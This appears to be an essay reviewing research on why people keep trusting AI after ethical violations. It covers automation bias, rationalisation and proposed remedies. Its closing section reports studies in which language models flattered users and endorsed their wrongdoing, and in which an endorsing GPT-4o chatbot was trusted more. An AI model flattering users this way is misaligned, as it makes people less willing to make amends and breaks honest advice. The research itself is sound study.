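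*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises a series of these experiments with more than 1,100 participants and concludes that ability violations were "much stronger than benevolence or integrity violations". If this is true of robots, the stronger version of the view is wrong, at least in this game.

The evidence about robots is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In the second study of the series, ability violations reduced every rating, and the amount participants lent, the most. But all the partners in that study were human, because the researchers wanted to check that the violations worked before trying them with robots. When they ran the game in person with human and robot partners, the type of violation made no difference to lending. The robot's overall trustworthiness fell further than the human's after an ability violation, but also after a benevolence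 violation.

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, give a fuller account of an in-person experiment. Forty-four people played with real money, and those with a robot partner had a Nao, a small humanoid, on the desk near them. Ability violations lowered ratings of ability the most. Ratings of benevolence and integrity also fell, as did the loans, but by similar amounts whichever violation the partner had committed. There were only about seven people in each of the six combinations of partner and violation, and Alarcon and colleagues warn that the sample was too small.

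*Trust Repair in Performance, Process, and Purpose Factors of Human-Robot Trust* (2020), another paper co-written by Air Force researchers, supports the view much more strongly. Process and purpose are roughly the machine equivalents of integrity and benevolence. After a robot behaved in an untrustworthy way, ratings of its process and purpose fell more than ratings of its performance, and only performance recovered. Similarly, in Kox and colleagues' experiment, only the ability rating rose significantly after the partner explained that it had chosen to put the participant in danger. But the explosion had lowered that rating more than the ratings of integrity and benevolence.

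### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from averaging ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity into one trustworthiness score. Consider an invented example that follows the pattern Alarcon and colleagues found. An ability violation lowers a robot's ability rating by 2 points and its benevolence and integrity ratings by 1 point each. An integrity violation lowers the ability rating by 0.5 points and the other two by 1 point each. The average falls by 1.33 points after the ability violation and 0.83 after the integrity violation, so the ability violation looks much worse even though both lowered benevolence and integrity equally.

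The questionnaires differ as well. The Air Force researchers used a scale written for human colleagues, with items such as whether the runner "tries hard to be fair". Malle and Ullman's moral trust score leaves out people who tick "Does Not Fit". The remaining people are probably those most inclined to take a robot's selfishness seriously, so leaving the others out would make moral violations look more damaging in the search game.

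Each game also makes a different violation easier to see. In Checkmate, the banker watches the runner blunder into buildings but never learns how much it earned. If a runner that seemed to do well sends back too little, she cannot be sure whether it kept her money or earned less than she thought. In the second study, participants may also have forgotten what the red boxes meant, as Alarcon suggests, and the researchers later added a reminder. In the search game, participants never see the robot search, so its incompetence appears only as a zero on the screen. When it is selfish, the screen shows how many coins it found and that it kept them. This difference alone may explain why, in each game, the more visible violation did more damage to trust.

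The amount of money at stake could also matter. The in-person bankers had $50, which they believed they had earned by solving maths problems, while the largest bonus in Nagy's search game was $1.40. People with more to lose may care mainly about whether they get their money back, and less about why they didn't. This would explain why the type of violation made no difference to in-person lending, but not why ability violations reduced lending most in the second study, where the sums were also much larger than in the search game.

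The last difference is whether the robot seems to have intentions. A robot that keeps money it cannot spend may confuse people more than it offends them. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought the Nao could betray them. After the violations, participants lent more to the robot than to the human.

But a machine can break a moral standard without being greedy. The robot in Kox and colleagues' study put speed ahead of safety, a priority a developer could easily build in, and participants judged it as they judged the human. The officer's AI is more like this robot than like the Nao. A military system might really prioritise a launcher over twelve civilians, so she has little reason to dismiss the recommendation as meaningless.

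There is good evidence that people apply moral standards to machines, and fairly good evidence that moral trust is hard to restore once they believe a machine harmed them by choice. The claim that a moral violation reduces trust more than an equally harmful mistake does depends largely on evidence from one search game, and the Air Force results are a reason to doubt that it holds for every task.

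### The trust that this view has to explain

Ethical violations do not break all trust in a machine. Participants in Textor and colleagues' focus groups said that the unethical AI could still be trusted to perform tasks. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their partner's ability higher after it explained that it had knowingly led them into danger.

One reply is that people keep working with an unethical machine because they have no good alternative. The teams in the three-mission experiments had to finish with the AI they were given. Participants in the search game could keep their own coins instead, and they did so more often when the robot was selfish. If the officer had a second, equally accurate system that had never recommended killing civilians, she would probably switch to it.

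This explains why people keep relying on the machine better than it explains why they keep trusting it. People with no alternative have no obvious reason to tell researchers that they trust the machine.

A defender of the view could answer that the focus groups only predicted that the AI would do its job well, which is not enough for trust. This answer is convincing for the search game. A participant may be sure that the selfish robot will find 4 coins in the next round, but she does not expect those coins to help her, so her confidence in its skill is not trust.

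The answer works less well for the officer. She wants to find launchers and expects the AI to help, and people could die if it sends her drone to the wrong place. She therefore trusts it in the ordinary sense, though for much less than she did before the apartment block. A defender of the view can still argue that she trusts the AI less and would drop it for an equally accurate system with a cleaner record, but not that her trust is gone.

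## The view that continued trust is automation bias

People often follow machines without much thought, and the officer who asks the AI for its next location may be doing the same. On this view, the trust that remains after an ethical violation is automation bias. The idea comes from aviation research, where the automated cue was usually a message on a cockpit screen and the evidence against it was on nearby instruments.

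### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Pilots make errors of commission when they act on a wrong cue, such as a message that recommends shutting down a healthy engine. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because no cue appeared, for instance when the aircraft drifts off its altitude and the autopilot gives no alert.

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reported on a flight simulation in which crews had to deal with an engine failure. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice, 75% of pilots with the automated checklist followed it, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error. Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less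 information when a checklist encourages them to rely on what it shows about the aircraft instead of on the aircraft's own systems.

This result is weaker than the percentages make it look. Degani and Palmer's *Electronic checklists* (1991) describes the same simulation, which had twelve crews and three checklists, two electronic and one paper. If four crews used each checklist, 75% against 25% would be three crews against one. If four of the eight crews being compared would have made the error with either checklist, at least three of them would be in the automated group by chance about a quarter of the time.

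An experiment in a simpler simulator gave better evidence. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA on her research with Mosier. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

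| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Six events that the aid missed | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| Six wrong instructions from the aid | 65% followed | No instructions |
| The other 88 events | 94% correct | 82% correct |

All but one of the people with the aid followed at least one of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. But people with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for people without it. Relying on the aid was a reasonable habit, but it worked badly at twelve events.

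Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but almost all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

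### Saving effort or trusting too much

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute these errors to using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People save mental effort where they can, and a cue that is nearly always right gives them a reason to stop checking the gauges, even if they don't think the machine is a better judge than they are.

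Aviation Today adds a social cause. People tend to put in less effort when they share a task with a group, and they may do the same when one member of the group is a computer. If so, making an AI a teammate could lead people to check it less. Adding more people may not solve the problem. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, those who worked in pairs made about as many errors as those who worked alone. The officer's two colleagues might therefore be less of a safeguard than they seem.

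The rival explanation is overtrust. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who study how people use automation, argued in 2010 that automation bias results from trusting too much that a system works properly. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* supports this with an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which most people expected an automated aid to do much better than a human aid before using either. Explaining to participants why the automated aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even though the researchers had told them it had made twice as many errors as the participants had.

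The results from Skitka's simulator give some support to each explanation. Participants thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions, which is some evidence against the overtrust account. A defender of that account could answer that participants knew the gauges were perfect, so any preference for the aid over the gauges was too much trust. The defender could add that participants made more errors of both kinds if they believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the task.

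Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked more closely at what people do when they make these errors. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could open the system's readings to check each diagnosis before accepting it. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Once a student had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had looked at and what the readings were.

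Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much too low. Only one student knew all the contrary facts and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

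Manzey and colleagues describe the four students as "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that they looked at the readings without paying attention to them. The students may instead have taken in the readings and then misremembered them to fit their decision, although the researchers asked straight away. In either case, few people seem to have weighed the evidence and then decided to trust the machine.

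The two explanations are therefore partly compatible. Too much trust may be one reason people stop paying attention, and Manzey and colleagues treat most automation bias as a problem of attention. But if people use the cue only to save effort, they should reject a bad recommendation once they look properly at the contrary evidence, whereas if they overtrust the system, some will still follow it.

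### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, by Perica Jovchevski, Stefan Buijsman and Mark Neerincx of Delft University of Technology, distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. The weak form is a failure to look at easily available contrary evidence, while the strong form persists after the person has taken that evidence in.

The evidence must be accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise the job requires must be able to recognise that it contradicts the cue, and must have a realistic chance to do so. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. If the analysts could not reasonably have checked the targets in that time, then on this definition the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation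 bias, and the fault may lie with whoever set the pace.

Their example of the weak form is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with the help of software. When the software gave wrong advice on simple cases, errors of commission rose by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3%, compared with students without the software. This was partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

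For the strong form, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's conflicting one. In 38 of these (about 7% of the total), the expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

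A sceptic could say that these experts were being sensible, because an expert who is unsure of an estimate and knows that the AI is usually good has a reason to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust depends on how good the system is, not on how confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy. An AI labels the applicant high-risk, and the loan officer follows it because it has usually been accurate, despite knowing that its data contain too few people with irregular incomes. The officer's low confidence does not excuse the decision, because the officer knew why the AI was likely to be wrong in this case.

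The loan officer is a convincing example, but the pathologists are a weaker one. In the other 29 of the 67 cases, deferring to the AI improved the estimate. The difference between 38 and 29 could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether deferring made these experts worse on average. Calling an expert biased in the 38 cases but not in the 29 is also odd if the reasons for deferring were the same in both.

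An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues provides clearer evidence. Participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's past choices and making their own prediction. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

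Skitka's scenario experiments, by contrast, found no preference for the computer among students who could see the contrary evidence. Two hundred students read about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant in which a computer and the gauges disagreed. The scenarios gave the reliability of each source and varied these figures so that neither source had an overall advantage. Skitka scored each choice to follow the computer as +1 and each choice to follow the gauges as −1. The averages were close to zero, at 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the power plant.

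In the car and power-plant scenarios, people tended to side with whichever source recommended acting, especially when acting was safe or doing nothing was dangerous. The officer's AI recommends strikes, so this preference for action could lead her to approve one, and an observer could mistake that for automation bias.

The kind of evidence people had against the machine may explain why these results differ. Strong automation bias was rare in Manzey and colleagues' experiment and absent on average in Skitka's scenarios, where that evidence was an instrument reading. It was more common when people had only their own uncertain judgement, as with the pathologists and the players. A moral objection is more like an uncertain judgement than an instrument reading, so people might defer to an AI on moral questions more readily than the scenarios suggest. However, this comparison covers only a few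 quite different experiments.

### The officer with each form of the bias

In the original case, the officer shows neither form of automation bias when she considers the strike on the apartment block, because she takes in the estimate of civilian deaths and acts on it.

Suppose instead that the AI's summary mentions only the launcher, and the estimate of civilian deaths is on a second screen. She has time to open that screen but approves the strike without doing so. This is weak automation bias, and she makes an error of commission. If the AI normally warns about civilians, she may also rely on the lack of a warning as evidence that the building is empty. In both cases, she never checked the facts that make the strike a violation.

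In the strong form, she reads the estimate, thinks the strike is wrong and approves it anyway because the AI recommends it.

A real case from the same line of work may illustrate the strong form. During the Iraq War in 2003, American operators of the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed errors in some of its displays.

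The operators' own psychology may not explain all of this. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the US Army's handling of Patriot with the US Navy's handling of AEGIS, another air-defence system, and argue that the Army's training and procedures favoured the system while the Navy's favoured the human operator. An officer who follows her AI because her training requires it may not have unusual trust in it.

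### Deference and the duty to judge

Jovchevski and colleagues think the two forms are wrong for different reasons. Weak automation bias is negligence, because the person should have looked. Strong automation bias is deference, in which the person treats the machine's judgement as more authoritative than their own simply because it comes from the machine.

Proponents' main argument against this kind of deference starts from debates about autonomous weapons. Many people think that a machine should not decide whom to kill because it cannot appreciate what a human life is worth, so militaries keep a person in the loop. That person serves this purpose only if they make a moral judgement, which requires being able to justify the decision by reasons specific to the case, such as who is in the building and what the launcher threatens. Someone who defers can only say that the system has usually been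 right. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't show that this strike is permissible, so the person hasn't made the moral judgement they were there to make.

They go further and suggest that an error made in this way is morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous system to which people had openly delegated the decision. This is harder to accept, because an officer who defers on some days and objects on others will still stop some strikes that an autonomous system would carry out. Their claim is more persuasive if her signature leads everyone else to believe that somebody has judged the strike when nobody has.

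A separate argument is that deferring to software can make a person's actions less autonomous. Suppose a radiologist is confident that a lump in a patient's lung looks dangerous but discharges the patient because the software has labelled it benign. The radiologist is acting against a belief they could easily bring to mind, so the action is not fully self-governed. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that this argument fails when the person is unsure and sincerely trusts the software more than their own judgement. In that case, they would question the person's autonomy only if the trust did not change as the software made more errors.

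They also allow that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something people cannot check. The AI has a track record of finding launchers, so the officer has good reason to defer to it on where they are. It has no comparable record of deciding how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher is worth. Deferring to it about the strike would therefore breach her duty to judge, but asking it for the next location need not.

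The argument is about what people ought to do, so even if it is right about strong automation bias, it gives no reason to think that people who keep trusting an unethical AI have that bias.

### Objections to the account

Automation bias requires evidence that contradicts the cue. In Skitka's simulator, the gauges were always right, so anyone who followed the aid against them made a mistake. An officer deciding whether to kill twelve people to destroy a launcher has no such gauge. The evidence against the strike may be her own moral judgement, and a colleague who knows the same facts might approve the strike without any bias. If the officer changes her mind after seeing the recommendation, it could have biased her or persuaded her.

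The best reply is to use her earlier judgement as the standard, as Rosbach and Klingbeil did with their participants. Suppose she records her view that the strike is wrong before she sees the recommendation. The AI then recommends the strike without offering any new fact or argument, and she approves it. She has deferred to the AI, whether or not the strike is wrong. Experiments on drone strikes and on ethical advice come close to this design. This reply establishes deference but not bias, because calling her deference a bias also implies that it was unwarranted.

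A more serious difficulty for the weak form is that participants in the experiments on unethical teammates rated the AI as unethical, so a failure to notice the violation cannot explain their trust.

A defender of this view could argue that participants recognised the violation only when asked about ethics, since these ratings came after the mission. The pilots who shut down their engines also gave careful answers on a questionnaire after the flight. But such late recognition is unlikely in *Towards Ethical AI*, where the AI apologised for its action or denied responsibility for it soon afterwards. An apology would have drawn attention to the violation even if participants had missed it.

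A better defence is that noticing one violation does not guarantee that people will check for another. The officer may remember the apartment block and still approve the next day's strike without opening the second screen. Weak automation bias could then explain why she approves a later violation, but not why she says that she trusts the AI.

Manzey and colleagues' results make even this less likely. Half of their students had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis it gave at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. If an ethical violation has the same effect as a failed diagnosis, people with an unethical AI should become less prone to automation bias. But the effect may differ. A wrong diagnosis is a reason to check the next one, but people might treat a violation as a fact about the AI's values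 and go on accepting its factual claims unchecked.

Automation bias is also a pattern of behaviour, whereas the evidence of continued trust after a violation is mostly ratings and remarks. Skitka's participants underrated the aid but followed its wrong instructions. Manzey and colleagues found that students who had seen an early failure slowly regained much of their trust as the aid kept working properly, but they still opened 97% of the readings they needed to check it, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. So a person can say that she trusts an AI again while still checking it as closely as before.

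On the overtrust account, trust ratings matter because too much trust causes automation bias. But then the bias cannot also explain why the trust survived, and something else has to explain why people kept so much of their trust in an AI they considered unethical. If the bias is instead only a way of saving effort, it explains little about trust.

A defender of this view might suggest that people keep using the AI out of habit and, when a researcher asks whether they trust it, infer from their own behaviour that they must. This would connect their use of the AI to their trust ratings. But their stated trust would then be a reason they found afterwards for their behaviour, which is closer to rationalisation than to automation bias.

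Textor and colleagues' focus groups trusted the AI only to perform tasks. The recommendation to strike the apartment block gave the officer a reason to doubt the AI's aims but not the locations it reports, so she may not be ignoring any contrary evidence when she asks for the next one. A defender of the automation bias view can reply that an AI that disregards civilians may leave them out of its reports, so the violation should also make her doubt some of its facts. She would then be wrong to approve the next strike without looking for civilians herself, though not wrong to send a drone, since that is a way to look for them.

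Institutions can also keep people following a system they do not trust. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues mention but do not count as evidence of automation bias, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that software could reliably predict reoffending but preferred to use it because it made their decisions professionally safer. Automation bias can be hard to separate from institutional pressure, as in the British Post Office scandal, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Kahn and colleagues treat the scandal as a notable case of automation bias, because people believed the system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. But they also quote a researcher who blames a "gross failure of management".

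Weak automation bias could well explain why someone approves a harmful recommendation without noticing the harm. Strong automation bias could explain why someone approves it after noticing the harm, though there is less evidence that this is common. Neither explains well why people who saw the violation and condemned it still expected the AI to be good at its job.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

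If continued trust is automation bias, the remedy is to make people think about each recommendation before they act on it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* proposes two tools for this.

A reflection machine is a program that questions the user about a recommendation without giving its own answer. In medicine, it might ask a doctor what else could explain the symptoms, or point out something unusual about the patient. Before the officer could approve a strike, it might ask her who could be in the building out of the drone's sight, then ask a further question based on her answer. Such questions lead someone with weak automation bias to recheck the evidence. Someone with strong automation bias has to give reasons for the strike itself, and may discover that her only reason is that the AI recommended it.

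A defeater is a signal, built into the system, that gives the user a reason to doubt a recommendation. There are two kinds:

- An undercutting defeater challenges the basis of the recommendation. It might show the officer that the AI counted the residents from video recorded at midday, when most of them were at work.
- A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion. It might show her that the launcher usually leaves the apartment block at night, so that a later strike could destroy it without killing anyone.

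Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a treatment for automation bias, because these put the contrary evidence directly in front of the user.

They cite early research suggesting that prompts to reflect can help, but their case for both tools rests mainly on how the tools should work. Older experiments provide some indirect evidence. Skitka tested something like a very simple reflection machine by adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the automated aid. This did not reduce errors of commission, and neither did telling people in training that they *must* verify each instruction. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes did help. People with this training followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of 6, compared with 3.8 after normal training. Errors of omission did not fall.

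Supporters of reflection machines can fairly say that a fixed word is easy to ignore, unlike a good question. But people can also learn to give stock answers, and Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection could become another formality. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user wrote. They also accept that the method needs time, which an officer under rocket fire may not have.

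Skitka's work is more encouraging about defeaters. In her scenarios, the contrary evidence was as prominent as the computer's recommendation, and the preference for the computer disappeared. A rebutting defeater would do much the same on a real screen. However, the scenarios also stated exactly how reliable each source was, which a real system often cannot do. Too many defeaters could overload users or lead them to dismiss the signals, and the right number probably depends on the job.

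Explaining the AI's recommendations is less promising. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to do so. They also cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which making people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced both kinds of error. Letting people see the system fail during training also looks useful, because few of Manzey and colleagues' students were misled a second time.

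These remedies are better suited to hidden violations than to obvious ones. A defeater could have helped the officer who never opened the second screen, and a reflection machine might have stopped the officer who approved a strike she thought was wrong. The officer who refused the strike already had the facts and had used her judgement. Both tools might make her more careful about the next strike, but neither would give her a reason to stop asking the AI where the launchers are.

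## The view that continued trust is rationalisation

A person who has worked with an AI, endorsed its recommendations or profited from them has a motive to keep thinking well of it. On this view, she keeps trusting the AI because stopping would mean admitting that she was wrong to trust it, and she then finds reasons that make the trust look earned.

Those reasons may be true. The officer might say that she asks the AI where launchers are because its locations are right 95 times in 100, and that figure might be correct. She is still rationalising if she would have kept asking anyway and the figure was just the best reason she could find.

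The view that continued trust is rationalisation fits the officer better if she approved the strike than if she refused it. The officer who refused has little to defend, apart from going back to the AI an hour later. Suppose instead that she approved the strike, the twelve residents died, and her unit later received a commendation for destroying the launcher. She could then hardly say that nobody should listen to the AI about strikes without implying that she was wrong to listen to it herself.

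### Dissonance after a choice

The best-known mechanism is cognitive dissonance. Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describes two pieces of information as dissonant when they do not fit together psychologically. Dissonance drives people to change their opinions or behaviour, much as hunger drives them to eat. The officer knows she approved the strike and believes it was wrong. She can't undo the approval, but she can change her mind about the strike or about the AI that recommended it.

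Festinger describes an experiment in which high-school girls rated 12 hit records, chose one of two they had found moderately attractive, and rated all 12 again. Girls who received only the record they had chosen now preferred it more strongly to the one they had rejected. Girls who received both records, or who did not yet know whether they would, showed no such change. Festinger concludes that people adjust their opinions only after a decision is settled. The officer's opinion of the AI should therefore improve after the strike, not while she is still deciding.

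*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports another experiment, in which students spent an hour on boring tasks and were then persuaded to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Half received $1 and half received $20. The students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. Festinger's explanation is that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a lie, so the better-paid students had less need to justify it to themselves.

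An order could work like the $20. An officer whose commander told her to follow the AI can explain why she approved the strike and still think the AI is dangerous. If she approved it at her own discretion, she has no such explanation, so she has more need to believe that the AI was right.

### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explains how people might reach the opinion they want. Sometimes people only want to be accurate, and sometimes they want a particular conclusion. Even then they can't believe whatever they like, because they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer and give up the conclusion if they can't. Their search for evidence is biased, since they remember the facts that help and don't notice that with a different goal they would have remembered others. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a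 phrase from earlier researchers.

An officer who wants to believe that her AI deserves trust can remember dozens of launchers it found, but she would struggle to argue that it cares about civilians. Motivated reasoning should therefore protect her performance trust much better than her moral trust. This fits Textor and colleagues' focus groups, where participants condemned the AI but said they would still trust it to perform tasks. However, someone with no such motive who judged competence and ethics separately would say the same thing, so these comments don't establish that participants were rationalising.

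Wanting to be accurate can reduce some biases. Kunda describes experiments by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. An inquiry that begins after the strike may come too late to change how the officer took in the AI's record. She may also have examined the AI's case for the strike less closely if she wanted the launcher destroyed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion could become less critical of its reasoning.

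Kunda also reports the most damaging criticism of this kind of research, that critics in the 1970s could explain all of its findings without appealing to people's motives. People may reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem more plausible given what they already believe. An officer who has seen the AI succeed for months has good grounds to expect it to be right again, whether or not she wants it to be.

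### Moral disengagement

Moral disengagement is psychologists' term for the ways people switch off self-blame. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, argues that people normally keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them, but that they can prevent this self-condemnation without giving up the standards. The table applies Bandura's mechanisms to the officer who approved the strike. The last column is an inference about her trust, which Bandura does not discuss.

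| Mechanism | What she might tell herself | Probable effect on her trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The strike saved families in the town | Protects it |
| Euphemism | There was some collateral damage | Protects it |
| Advantageous comparison | The enemy's rockets have killed far more people | Protects it |
| Displaced responsibility | The AI told me to do it | Lowers it |
| Diffused responsibility | Three officers and an AI worked on this | Little effect |
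| Minimised harm | There were probably fewer than twelve people inside | Protects moral trust but lowers performance trust |
| Blaming the victims | They knew there was a launcher outside | Protects it |

Many of Bandura's examples are military. Soldiers have described bombing missions as "servicing the target", and Bandura cites experiments in which people behaved more cruelly when an aggressive act had a harmless-sounding name. People also find it easier to hurt others whose suffering they cannot see, as when an officer watches a building through a drone's camera.

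Moral disengagement can explain why the officer forgives herself, but it explains less well why she trusts the AI. If she decides the strike was justified, she excuses the AI along with herself. But she could also excuse herself by blaming the AI, and then her motive to protect herself would lower her trust. She may be less likely to blame the AI if she has to keep working with it, because she would need to explain why she still relies on a machine she blames for twelve deaths.

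The timing of a justification also matters. Bandura writes that people usually justify harmful conduct to themselves before they engage in it. If the thought of families in the town led the officer to approve the strike, it was one of her reasons, even if a bad one, but if she thought of them only afterwards, it was a rationalisation. She might give an inquiry the same answer in both cases.

### Why rationalisation can be useful

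Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalisation often helps people. Cushman defines it as acting first and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. People often adopt these beliefs and desires. In one experiment, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had subliminally chosen one holiday destination over another, such as Greece over Thailand. Participants then liked the destination they thought they had chosen more than they had before.

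Rationalisation can lead people to true beliefs because they act partly from instinct, habit and social norms, which can contain useful information that they have never put into words. It would be a terrible way to form beliefs if people acted only from good reasons or by mistake. Cushman imagines an infant who crawls to a high place and pulls back from the edge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant concludes from its own behaviour that heights are dangerous, it has made up a reason for what it did and has also learned something true.

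The officer may ask the AI for the next launcher simply because she does so every hour. When a colleague asks why, she says that she trusts it to find launchers. This belief did not cause her request, and she reached it by rationalising her habit. But she formed the habit over weeks in which the AI's locations were nearly always right, so the belief is probably correct and her performance trust is calibrated.

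The same habit could also mislead her. It contains no information about how the AI weighs civilian deaths, so she would be wrong to conclude from it that the AI is a good judge of strikes. If she formed the habit because her commander insisted on it, she may learn more from it about the commander than about the AI. Cushman accepts that rationalisation sometimes does harm and claims only that it is beneficial on average. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes the evidence that people rationalise.

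If Cushman is right, showing that the officer rationalised would not show that her trust was a mistake. Whether it was a mistake depends on how good the AI is at what she trusts it to do.

### What the view predicts

If people keep trusting an unethical AI to protect themselves, several things should follow:

- People who acted on its unethical advice should keep more trust in it than onlookers who saw the same advice and the same results.
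- People who chose freely to follow the advice should keep more trust than people who had to follow it.
- People who benefited from the violation should keep more trust than people who did not.
- People's reasons should change to fit their choice. An officer who said last week that protecting civilians was the most important quality in a targeting system might, after approving the strike, say that accuracy matters more.

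The prediction about benefits is the least secure, because the mechanisms lead to different predictions. Kunda's account suggests that anyone who profits from an AI has a motive to think well of it. But in the experiment with the boring tasks, people who received more money changed their opinions less. If the officer knew in advance that she would get a large bonus for destroying the launcher, the bonus would explain her approval and she would have less dissonance to reduce. An unexpected commendation could not have been her reason for approving the strike, so it would leave the dissonance in place and give her a motive to think well of the AI.

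Comparing people who follow an AI's advice with onlookers can also mislead, because those who follow it may already trust the AI more and usually know more about how well it works. The readers of Textor and colleagues' scenarios were onlookers, while the people in the missions had also seen the AI do its job, so researchers can't simply compare the two groups.

None of the three papers on unethical AI teammates makes these comparisons, so none shows directly that participants rationalised the AI's violations. Participants in *Towards Ethical AI* also had little to rationalise, because the AI took the unethical action itself and the researchers had chosen the AI for the team.

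### AI that endorses its user's conduct

Better evidence of a self-serving motive comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter their users or agree with them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people trust an AI more when it approves of what they have done.

They first measured how often 11 models did this. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On average, they sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

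Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared an AI that endorsed the user with one that criticised them. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from the same forum, without knowing that the forum had judged this person to be in the wrong. They read a single reply that either supported or criticised the person's actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the two versions of this chatbot both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

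The table shows the estimated effect of an endorsing AI compared with a critical one. The trust ratings run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with Malle and Ullman's questionnaire.

| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI label also varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
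| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. People trusted the endorsing AI more, both as a capable adviser and a moral one, even though it had made them less willing to apologise. They also seem to have thought its opinion was neutral. According to the preprint, participants called the AI objective or fair about as often when it endorsed them as when it criticised them. This looks a lot like the illusion of objectivity that Kunda describes.

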